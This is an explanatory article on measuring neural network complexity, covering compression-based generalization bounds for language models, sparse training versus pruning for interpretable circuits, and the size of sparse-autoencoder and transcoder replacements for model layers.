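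In experiments, regret correlated strongly with the generalization gap, the difference between a network's performance on training data and on new data. The correlation was 0.92 across 540 networks trained on CIFAR10 and above 0.9 across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. Another estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of at most 0.25 on CIFAR10. Three of the CIFAR-100 networks had learned so little that the theorem doesn't apply to them. Their regret was negative, so it can't be a description length.

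### Why a short code limits the error on new data

A network with a short description can't have memorised much, so good performance on its training data is evidence that it will do well on new data. For n independent training examples and a code length of L bits, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For any single network chosen in advance, the probability that its training error is far below its true error shrinks exponentially as n grows. Training searches through many networks, which makes it more likely that at least one will have a misleadingly low training error. But at most 2^L networks can have codes of L bits, so there are few chances for this to happen among networks with short codes. Alice and Bob must fix the code before seeing the training data, or they could give a one-bit code to whichever network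 training produced.

The same bound applies to trees. With the code from the first example, a 1,000-leaf tree that tests 100 yes-or-no features takes about 10,000 bits. If it was trained on 60,000 examples, then with 95% confidence its true error is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. For a 1,000-bit model, the margin is under 8 points. For the pruned MNIST network, which takes 400,000 bits, the margin is 152 points. Such a bound is called vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

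Yang and colleagues derive a related bound from the regret, but it is always vacuous. It includes the number of bits needed to state which examples the network trained on, and that number alone is so large that the bound never rules out the network getting every test example wrong. The case for using regret therefore depends on the measured correlations.

### Bounds for language models

Arora and co-authors used compression to derive generalization bounds for deep networks in 2018, but language models were too large for non-vacuous bounds until Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues published *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* in 2023. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, using a fixed random projection to turn a fairly short list of numbers into all the changes to the weights, so they had to encode only the list.

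The version with 124 million parameters had a proven bound of 12.12 bits per token (a word or part of a word), against 15.62 for random guessing. The bound for an ordinary GPT-2 of the same size was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is worse than random guessing. But the compression badly damaged the model, which scored 10.53 on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary GPT-2, and often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

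That bound treated each document as one example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted each token instead, which made n so much larger that longer codes could still give useful bounds. This let them use existing models with the weights rounded to two bits each. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, they proved bounds of 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, 4.51 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The largest model has the weakest bound because its code is about ten times as long as the smallest model's. Unlike the earlier bounds, these apply only to new continuations of passages in the sample, not to new passages.

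In the same paper, GPT-2 models learned either number sequences generated by short formulas or random sequences of the same numbers. As the researchers shortened the models' code by rounding the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much sooner than the formula-generated ones. This fits the two-part picture, in which a rule takes fewer bits than a list of exceptions.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) extends the theory to models whose training data grow in proportion to their parameters. Its bound tightens as models grow, partly because the loss varies less between tokens in larger models and partly because rounding their weights degrades them less.

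### Requential coding

Qiu and colleagues' method, requential coding, gives the tightest bounds so far for billion-parameter language models. They argue that the older codes count irrelevant bits. Storing rounded weights takes more bits as the number of weights grows, even if the network has learned almost nothing, and a prequential code gets longer as the amount of data grows, even if most of the data is unpredictable noise.

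Requential coding describes a student model that learns from text it generates itself:

1. The student generates numbered candidate batches of text, using a random number generator whose seed Alice and Bob share.
2. A teacher model, which learns from real text, accepts one candidate. The rule for choosing it makes the accepted batch equivalent to a random sample from the teacher.
3. The code records the number of the accepted candidate, the student trains on that batch, and the process repeats.

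Bob has the same student and seed, so he can regenerate each accepted batch from its number and repeat the training without the teacher.

Each step takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. If the text were a series of coin flips, and the teacher predicted 75% heads while the student predicted 50%, each flip would take about 0.19 bits. Once their predictions agreed, further flips would take almost no bits. A prequential code would still use one bit for every flip of a fair coin.

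For models with 100 million parameters, the code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as prequential coding. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it took about one bit per parameter, and less for larger models. The resulting bounds were better than those for a hypothetical method that rounds every weight to four bits without losing accuracy. At equal loss, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones, which is further evidence that the number of parameters is a poor measure of what a network has learned.

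However, the code describes the student, not the model trained on real text. Producing the code can also be extremely slow, because the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated how long the codes would be without producing them.

### How precisely must the weights be known?

A weight takes fewer bits to describe if we can change it a lot without harming the network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights can give the same function.

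They consider all the settings near the trained weights that increase the loss by at most ε. The larger the volume of this region, the fewer bits it takes to specify a point in it. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Specifying a point therefore takes about

λ × log₂(1/ε)

bits. If the loss depends separately on each of d weights, λ is usually d/2. Two such weights have a λ of 1 and take about 20 bits for an ε of one in a million. If only one of them affects the loss, λ is 1/2 and the cost is 10 bits. Networks have many redundant combinations of weights, so their λ can be far below d/2.

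Urdshals and colleagues also prove that, for n data points, some two-part code exceeds the ideal code length by only about λ log n. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly.

To test the connection, they used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters at many stages of training. At each stage, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5, and separately estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. Models with a larger estimated λ needed finer rounding. Over much of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98.

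This is good evidence that the two measures are related, but it is weaker than the R² suggests. Both quantities rise during training, so measurements from successive stages of one run would probably correlate anyway. The fits also leave out some stages. The theory concerns very small increases in loss, whereas an increase of 0.5 typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 40%, though other thresholds gave similar results. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so researchers can't check the estimates directly.

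### Epiplexity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that limits the running time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within time T, let P\* be the one with the smallest two-part code:

P\* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E means the average over the possible data. The epiplexity is |P\*|, the number of bits in the best model that runs within the time limit. The second term for that program, the "time-bounded entropy", is the number of bits that remain unpredictable. Epiplexity is a property of the data and the time limit, so it may differ from the complexity of any particular network trained on the data.

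Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks of various sizes and measuring them with prequential regret or requential coding. The prequential estimates are usually several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

In one experiment, networks had to predict the state of a cellular automaton after 48 updates. A cellular automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30's output was effectively random for the networks, so entropy was high and epiplexity was close to zero. Rule 54 produced high epiplexity because its patterns are complicated but partly predictable. Each rule can be specified in eight bits,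 so counting those bits would not distinguish the three cases.

The order of the data also affects epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from that order were better at judging who was ahead in a position, though no better at chess puzzles. Among text, chess games and small images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail.

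### A measure without a code or a surrogate

Effective degrees of freedom measure a model's complexity by how much its predictions depend on its training labels. For each training example, we change the label slightly, retrain the model, and divide the change in the prediction for that example by the change in the label. The sum of these ratios is the effective degrees of freedom. A model that always predicts the average of n labels has one degree of freedom, because each of the n ratios is 1/n, while a table that memorises the labels has n, because each prediction equals its label and so each ratio is 1.

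In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) adapted a version of this measure to small networks with yes-or-no outputs. Because yes-or-no labels can't change slightly, they flipped a few labels at a time and retrained the network. Their estimates stayed stable even when the network was a poor model of the data, while estimates based on cross-validation often did not. The method needs far too much retraining to use on a large language model. It also measures how flexibly a network responds to its data, so a complicated function that ignored the labels would have zero degrees of freedom.

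### Why a short code can be unreadable

A small surrogate with high fidelity always provides a short code for a network's outputs, because we can write down the surrogate and then the exceptions, but a short code doesn't always provide such a surrogate. A requential code is a list of candidate numbers, and we would learn nothing from reading it about how the network turns inputs into outputs. To use it, Bob has to repeat the training, which leaves him with the same unreadable weights he would have had without the code. The short lists in Lotfi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments are also hard to interpret, since each entry affects a huge number of weights. Pruning and rounding keep the code close to the network's structure, but they don't necessarily make the network easier to explain.

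These codes are short partly because they leave out everything Alice and Bob already share, such as the network's architecture, the training procedure and the random seed. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) cautions that the bits in such a measure count how much a learner improves its predictions and do not describe the meaning of what it has learned.

A readable surrogate can also be extremely long. In the exact single-feature tree for parity on 20 inputs, each path is easy to follow because it has only 20 yes-or-no questions. But the whole tree takes about 8.4 million bits in the encoding used earlier, eight times as many as a plain table of the outputs. By contrast, a program that adds up the inputs and checks whether the total is odd fits on one line.

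A longer program may be more useful than a short one, even when the short one is easy to read. Finzi and colleagues trained two kinds of network on rule 54. One could work through the updates one by one, and with enough computing power it seems to have learned the short, exact rule. The other predicted the final row directly and did better with less computing power. It had a longer description, probably because it had to learn which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Someone predicting the row by hand might also prefer to know about those patterns, even though the eight-bit rule determines all of them.

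## Is a sparser network easier to explain?

A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero. Sparse networks take fewer bits to store, and they might also be easier to explain, because each unit has fewer connections to follow. Engineers can make one by pruning, which deletes weights after training, or by forcing most weights to zero during training. In experiments so far, pruning has not made a network's decisions simpler. Sparse training has produced much smaller circuits, but a small circuit can misrepresent how the network works.

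A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that carries out one task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate all the other parts, usually by fixing each at its average activity, and check whether the circuit still does the task. The circuit is then a surrogate for the original network, and the surrogate class is the set of smaller networks that could be cut out of the original. The circuit's size can be a count of its nodes, such as single units, or of its edges, the nonzero weights that connect nodes.

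### Pruning a finished network

Early studies of individual units in pruned image classifiers, such as one by Jonathan Frankle and David Bau in 2019, found that pruning did not make the units easier to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) extended the comparison to other levels, from the weights up to whole decisions.

The network was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. The main pruning method, Wanda, removes the weights with the smallest product of weight and typical input. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and then retrained the network to recover accuracy. Retraining changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also retrained an unpruned copy as a control.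 The original network classified 83.7% of test images correctly, the control 81.6%, and the network with 90% of its weights removed 61.5%.

| Level | Measure | Simpler if | Original | Retrained only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap | Higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons | How well a neuron singles out a class | Higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
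| Neurons | Spread of responses across classes | Lower | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Learned features | How well a feature singles out a class | Higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Circuits | Share of all nodes | Lower | 15.0% | Slightly larger | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuits | Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | Lower | 0.177 | – | 0.184 | 0.197 |
| Attribution maps | Advantage over a random map | Higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

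Pruning simplified only the weights. Pruning at 70% doubled the modularity gap, which measures how much more cleanly the network's units split into separate groups than they would with shuffled weights. But when Zhang shuffled only the surviving weights and kept the pattern of deletions, the gap was 0.33, so most of the added structure came from which weights were missing.

The neurons became worse at singling out a class, and retraining alone accounted for the loss. The learned features, which come from a sparse autoencoder (a dictionary of patterns fitted to the network's activity), changed little. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) similarly found that dictionaries fitted to the unpruned language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B still worked well on pruned versions, which suggests that pruning leaves much of the internal representation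 in place.

Attribution maps mark the pixels that drive a prediction. One test deletes the marked pixels first and records how fast the network's confidence falls, with a faster fall normally counting as a better map. Confidence fell faster in the pruned networks, but it also fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels in random order, because the pruned networks were more fragile. When Zhang ablated a random 10% of nodes, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the one pruned to 70% kept half, and the one pruned to 90% kept 2%.

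### Circuits with fewer weights and as many nodes

For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the network's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. In the unpruned network, a typical circuit contains 15% of the 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000. With or without pruning, the circuits are far too large for anyone to read as an explanation.

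Circuits in the four networks pruned with Wanda contained a larger share of all nodes than those in the original network, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Retraining without pruning also enlarged the circuits, but by less. At most 35 of the 100 classes had a smaller circuit after pruning. None of the other settings Zhang tried gave a clear decrease, although with one way of ablating nodes, a network pruned to 90% no longer showed a clear increase.

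Counting weights would have suggested the opposite. The circuits in the pruned networks had about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. As a share of the remaining weights, the circuits grew slightly, from 22.8% in the unpruned network to 24.2% at 70% sparsity and 24.9% at 90%.

There is good evidence that these circuits matter to the network's accuracy on their classes. Zhang pruned the network to 70% without retraining, then restored some of the deleted weights. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% after Zhang restored the weights in their circuit. Classes with larger circuits in the original network also tended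 to lose more accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a correlation of about 0.4.

Zhang suggests that pruning fails to simplify decisions because it removes weights from a computation that took shape while the network was dense. If so, a network kept sparse from the start of training might develop a differently organised computation. The experiments covered only two closely related vision transformers, so they don't show whether pruning simplifies other kinds of network.

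### Training with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the nodes to be active at once.

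The layers of a transformer pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in that list is a channel. In a dense network, each unit can read from and write to every channel, so the network can spread one concept across many of them. A network whose units have only a few connections can't do this easily. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which announced the work, describes the aim as models that work in "simpler, more traceable steps".

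To test whether this worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They looked for the smallest circuit for each task as follows:

1. Give every node an adjustable number. The node stays if its number is positive. Otherwise, its activity is fixed at its average over the training data.
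2. Adjust these numbers to minimise the model's loss on the task plus a penalty for each node that stays. Switching a node on or off has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth curve.
3. Rank the nodes by their numbers, and find how many are needed to reach a target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

A circuit's size is the number of edges among its surviving nodes. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its circuit sizes across the 20 tasks, which stops one huge circuit from dominating.

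Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted Python code equally well. The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges, and the ratio was similar across the target losses they tried. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

Zhang's results are a reason for caution about the factor of 16, because counting edges inherently favors sparse networks. If six nodes feed six others, a dense network has 36 edges between them, while a sparse one may have only a few. In a later replication that counted nodes instead, sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and by a smaller margin. The benefit therefore seems real, but a factor of 16 in edges probably overstates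 how much less there is to understand.

### Reading the circuits

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first unit to find where the string opened and copies the second unit's value to the current position, where it determines which mark the model writes. The circuit's central components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this explanation uses nine of them.

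A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Because the circuit averages instead of counting, the model should close too few brackets in a long nested list, where brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average is lower. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the full model to make errors, as expected from the explanation.

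These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size is, because they concern how the whole model behaves on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because the circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the explanation add another 1,217. Most of what those connections do on other text is unexplained. Gao and colleagues write that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability".

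### The cost of sparsity

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model predicted better and had smaller circuits, since there were more possible connections to choose from. Training on more text also improved prediction, but it generally enlarged the circuits.

The main obstacle is computing power. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this is due to training methods that could improve, but part is due to hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into dense blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models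 of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, from November 2026, still describes keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult.

### From sparse models to dense ones

Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by placing a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps, one translating the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and the other doing the reverse. They trained the sparse model and its bridges together so that a computation could start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the dense model.

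They then changed a single channel in a sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Altering the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can be used to find something that influences the dense model, but not that the two models work the same way throughout.

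Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how hard it is to establish that a sparse and a dense model share a circuit. Their models predicted the next step of simple logical proofs. They listed the ten most-used attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on either, averaged 0.67 on successful cases. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken ties in a fixed order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. Groups of connections overlapped about as much as random selections did. In one example they examined closely, the two models followed the same broad route through different components, so low overlap doesn't rule out a shared method.

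Another approach avoids training a sparse model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote each weight matrix W of a finished dense model as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a new unit, which reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Yan and colleagues applied this method to all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero values with a little more training. The resulting model predicted text as well as a sparse-trained model with the same number of nonzero weights (losses of 3.44 and 3.45), and the method used less than 1% as much training text. The method also worked on a model with 27 billion parameters when applied to one matrix at a time.

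On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two approaches were about equally good. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuit barely hurt performance or improved it, so those circuits weren't necessary for the task. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' ablation results, because Yan and colleagues' sparse-trained model was much less sparse, with about a third of its weights nonzero, and had no limit on how many units could be active.

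The comparison with Zhang is more informative. Both methods start from a finished dense network, but pruning keeps the original units and this decomposition creates new ones. The new units also have to be sparse. When Yan and colleagues split a matrix into exact but dense factors, the circuits needed more edges.

### Can we interpret a single weight?

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked when a single weight matters across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function to describe those places, for example as places where the word is *import* or *from*.

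To test the description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied. If the description is good, keeping the weight only in those places recovers most of its benefit, and keeping it only in the other places recovers little. A weight passed if its description met both conditions reliably on new text. The function also couldn't apply to more than half of all positions, because a function that applied everywhere would recover the full benefit without explaining anything.

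| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, and the sparse one did about six times better. This evidence doesn't depend on finding small circuits, because each test changes one weight in an otherwise intact model. But single weights in the dense models rarely had much effect, which makes them harder to describe. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the test. A passing description states only when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that it doesn't explain what the weight computes.

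Limiting how many neurons are active at once can also help, even if the weights aren't sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a story model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at a time. A language model described neurons and then used the descriptions to predict when each one would be active. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce one of the story model's predictions, though finding a circuit for one prediction is a less ambitious goal than finding one for a whole task. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense one, which is a smaller drawback than the extra computation that sparse weights require.

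### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Searching for the smallest circuit that does a task can find one that the model doesn't use. Zhang warns that such circuits can follow rules the model doesn't compute, exploit a rescaling step inside the model, or respond differently to new inputs. The replication that counted nodes, published in February 2026, found all these problems in sparse models trained on children's stories.

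One test used a nonsense task. The normal task was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo ran home," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No sensible model of English does this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed only about ten nodes. That difference is some reassurance, but 30 nodes would still look like a small circuit to anyone who didn't know the task was nonsense.

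The nonsense circuit was accurate on its task but had almost no fidelity to the full model. Gao and colleagues' search also rewards right answers rather than agreement with the model, so it can't distinguish an accurate circuit from a faithful one. Zhang avoided this by training circuits to match the network's own decisions, including its mistakes.

In other cases, the task was genuine but parts played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. One unit was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. Another seemed to detect questions in the circuit, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. In a third case, an attention head focused on the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only parts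 that responded strongly to names.

The replication also tested circuits on inputs unlike those used to find them. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model had to continue with the pronoun for the first person. Every example used to find the circuit had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also get them right by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 met the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that relied on this shortcut and were nearly always wrong on same-gender sentences.

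This is partly due to layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Removing most nodes during the search reduces the total activity, so this step amplifies the rest. A few nodes that each push weakly towards the right answer can then look sufficient. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It improved their performance on same-gender sentences for one model but worsened it for a smaller one. In Zhang's experiments, leaving the scale free would have made the pruned networks' circuits look smaller than the original's.

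These tests are weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits. The replication set ablated activity to zero instead of its average because this usually gave smaller circuits, but averages might have given more faithful ones. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted the full model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, which the wrong-rule circuits would fail to do. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activity with values from other inputs. The problem lies in how the search chooses circuits, so sparse training could still be useful with a better search.

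### When the answer depends on the threshold

Even with a fixed method, the model with the smaller circuit at one level of fidelity may have the larger circuit at another. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) showed this with two dense versions of GPT-2 Small. Both received the same further training, but one was also trained with small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, which is called adversarial training.

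The adversarially trained model had simpler internal representations by two measures. A learned dictionary of features reconstructed its activity with 2.65% less error, and 26% fewer of those features were active on the test task. Both models were over 99% accurate on this task, which was to finish a sentence such as "When Ana and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to" with the right name.

Elimadi ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP layers by importance and kept the top k. The other connections received the activity from a version of the sentence with the names swapped. If Y is how strongly the model prefers the right name, the share of behaviour that the circuit recovers is:

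F(k) = (Y(circuit) − Y(swapped)) / (Y(full) − Y(swapped))

If Y is 3 for the full model, −3 when everything comes from the swapped sentence, and 2.4 for the circuit, then F is 5.4/6, or 90%. Elimadi calls F faithfulness, but it depends only on outputs, so it is closer to fidelity than to mechanistic faithfulness. The table gives the number of connections each model needed.

| Behaviour recovered | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
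|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarially trained model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At 70%, the standard model appears simpler. It ties with the adversarially trained model at 80% and 85%, but at 95% it needs eight times as many connections, about half of those available. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other models trained that way and with different training text. Elimadi regards anything below 85% as too inaccurate to count as a circuit. By that standard, the simpler representations go with circuits that are the same size or smaller, but measuring only at 85% would have shown no difference.

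The size-fidelity frontiers of the two models cross, so comparing them at a single point can't show which model is simpler. Similarly, when Sheng and Fu ranked groups of models by circuit size, the order differed between a strict limit on the loss and a looser one. Gao and colleagues' result is more robust in this respect because their sparse model's circuits were smaller at every loss they tried.

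These experiments support sparse training more strongly than they support circuit size as a measure of how explainable a network is. The single-weight tests and the bracket circuit's predictions both favour sparse training without treating a small circuit as evidence in itself. One could test Zhang's explanation directly by training a vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch and comparing its circuits with a dense network's. The comparison would count nodes and require each circuit to agree with the decisions of the network it came from.

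## How large is a readable replacement for a language model?

The circuits in the previous section were mostly made of a network's own units. In a language model, many of these units are hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often replace a layer with a much larger set of new units, only a few of which are active at a time. The replacement can have several times as many weights as the layer it copies, so it counts as simpler only if we measure just the part used on a single input.

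### Dictionaries of features

At each position in a text, a layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its activation. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds this list from a large dictionary of patterns called features:

1. The encoder gives every feature a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation.
2. A rule sets most of the scores to zero, for example by keeping only the 32 largest.
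3. The decoder multiplies each feature's own list of numbers by its score and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the weights so that the sum is close to the original activation. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading passages that activate it.

An autoencoder describes an activation without showing how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda instead explored replacing MLP layers with transcoders, the kind of replacement layer in Olah's toy model. It isn't clear which of the two fits better for a given number of active features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published comparisons rank them differently. In one comparison, transcoders did worse in all six layers tested.

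### A copy larger than the original

Suppose each activation in a small language model has 768 numbers, and each MLP layer has 3,072 units. Each layer needs 768 × 3,072 weights to read its input and the same number to write its output, or about 4.7 million in total. A transcoder that copies the layer using 16,384 features needs 768 weights to read and 768 to write for each feature, or about 25 million in total. By parameter count, the copy is more than five times as complex as the original.

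But if only 32 features are active, the output depends directly on just their 49,152 weights, about 1% as many as in the original layer. This leaves less for a person to read but doesn't reduce the computation, because the encoder still has to score all 16,384 features to find the active ones.

Sometimes the inactive features matter too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a circuit in which features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off, which a list of active features doesn't show.

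### The cost of one activation

We can also measure the saving in bits. Naming one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits, and we can allow 8 bits for its value. An activation with 32 active features then takes 32 × (14 + 8) = 704 bits, while sending its 768 numbers directly at 8 bits each takes 6,144 bits.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give the general formula. With D features in the dictionary, L₀ of them active and B bits per value, the code needs at most about

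L₀ × (B + log₂D)

bits. They applied it to a published autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active. At 7 bits per value, each activation takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the raw numbers.

They also considered an extreme dictionary with a separate feature for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time. They calculated that it needs 13,993 bits, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets. The formula adds them, which gives 2,006 bits. With this correction, the ordinary autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, but by a much smaller margin, and the extreme dictionary needs fewer than the raw numbers. The comparison also favours the autoencoder because it loses 7% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing.

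### Should the dictionary's own bits count?

These figures leave out the decoder, which the receiver needs to turn the code back into an activation. In a two-part code, we would add its length to the total. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that we send the decoder only once, so its share of the total becomes negligible as the number of activations grows. In the 16,384-feature example, the decoder has about 12.6 million weights, which take 101 million bits at 8 bits each. Each coded activation saves 5,440 bits, so the total savings exceed the decoder's length after about 18,500 tokens, if we ignore the loss of accuracy. Over a billion tokens, the decoder adds only 0.1 bits per token.

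That argument works for describing a long stream of activations, but the layer itself is a single fixed object, so the transcoder's size can't be averaged over many activations. At 8 bits per weight, the whole transcoder takes about 201 million bits and the original layer takes 38 million.

Leaving the dictionary's size out of the total also favours memorisation. The dictionary with one feature per passage takes only 2,006 bits per activation, even though the number of entries in it has 602 digits.

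How much of the feature dictionary should count toward the replacement's size depends on what a human reader wants to learn. Explaining one prediction requires looking up only the features active on that input, but a reader checking whether the model has any feature related to deception may have to go through the whole dictionary.

### Fidelity rises slowly with size

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but with diminishing returns. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured this on embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text. For abstracts of astronomy papers, with 16 of n features active, the error was about

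0.61 × n^(−0.12)

Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by only 8%, and halving the error takes more than 300 times as many features.

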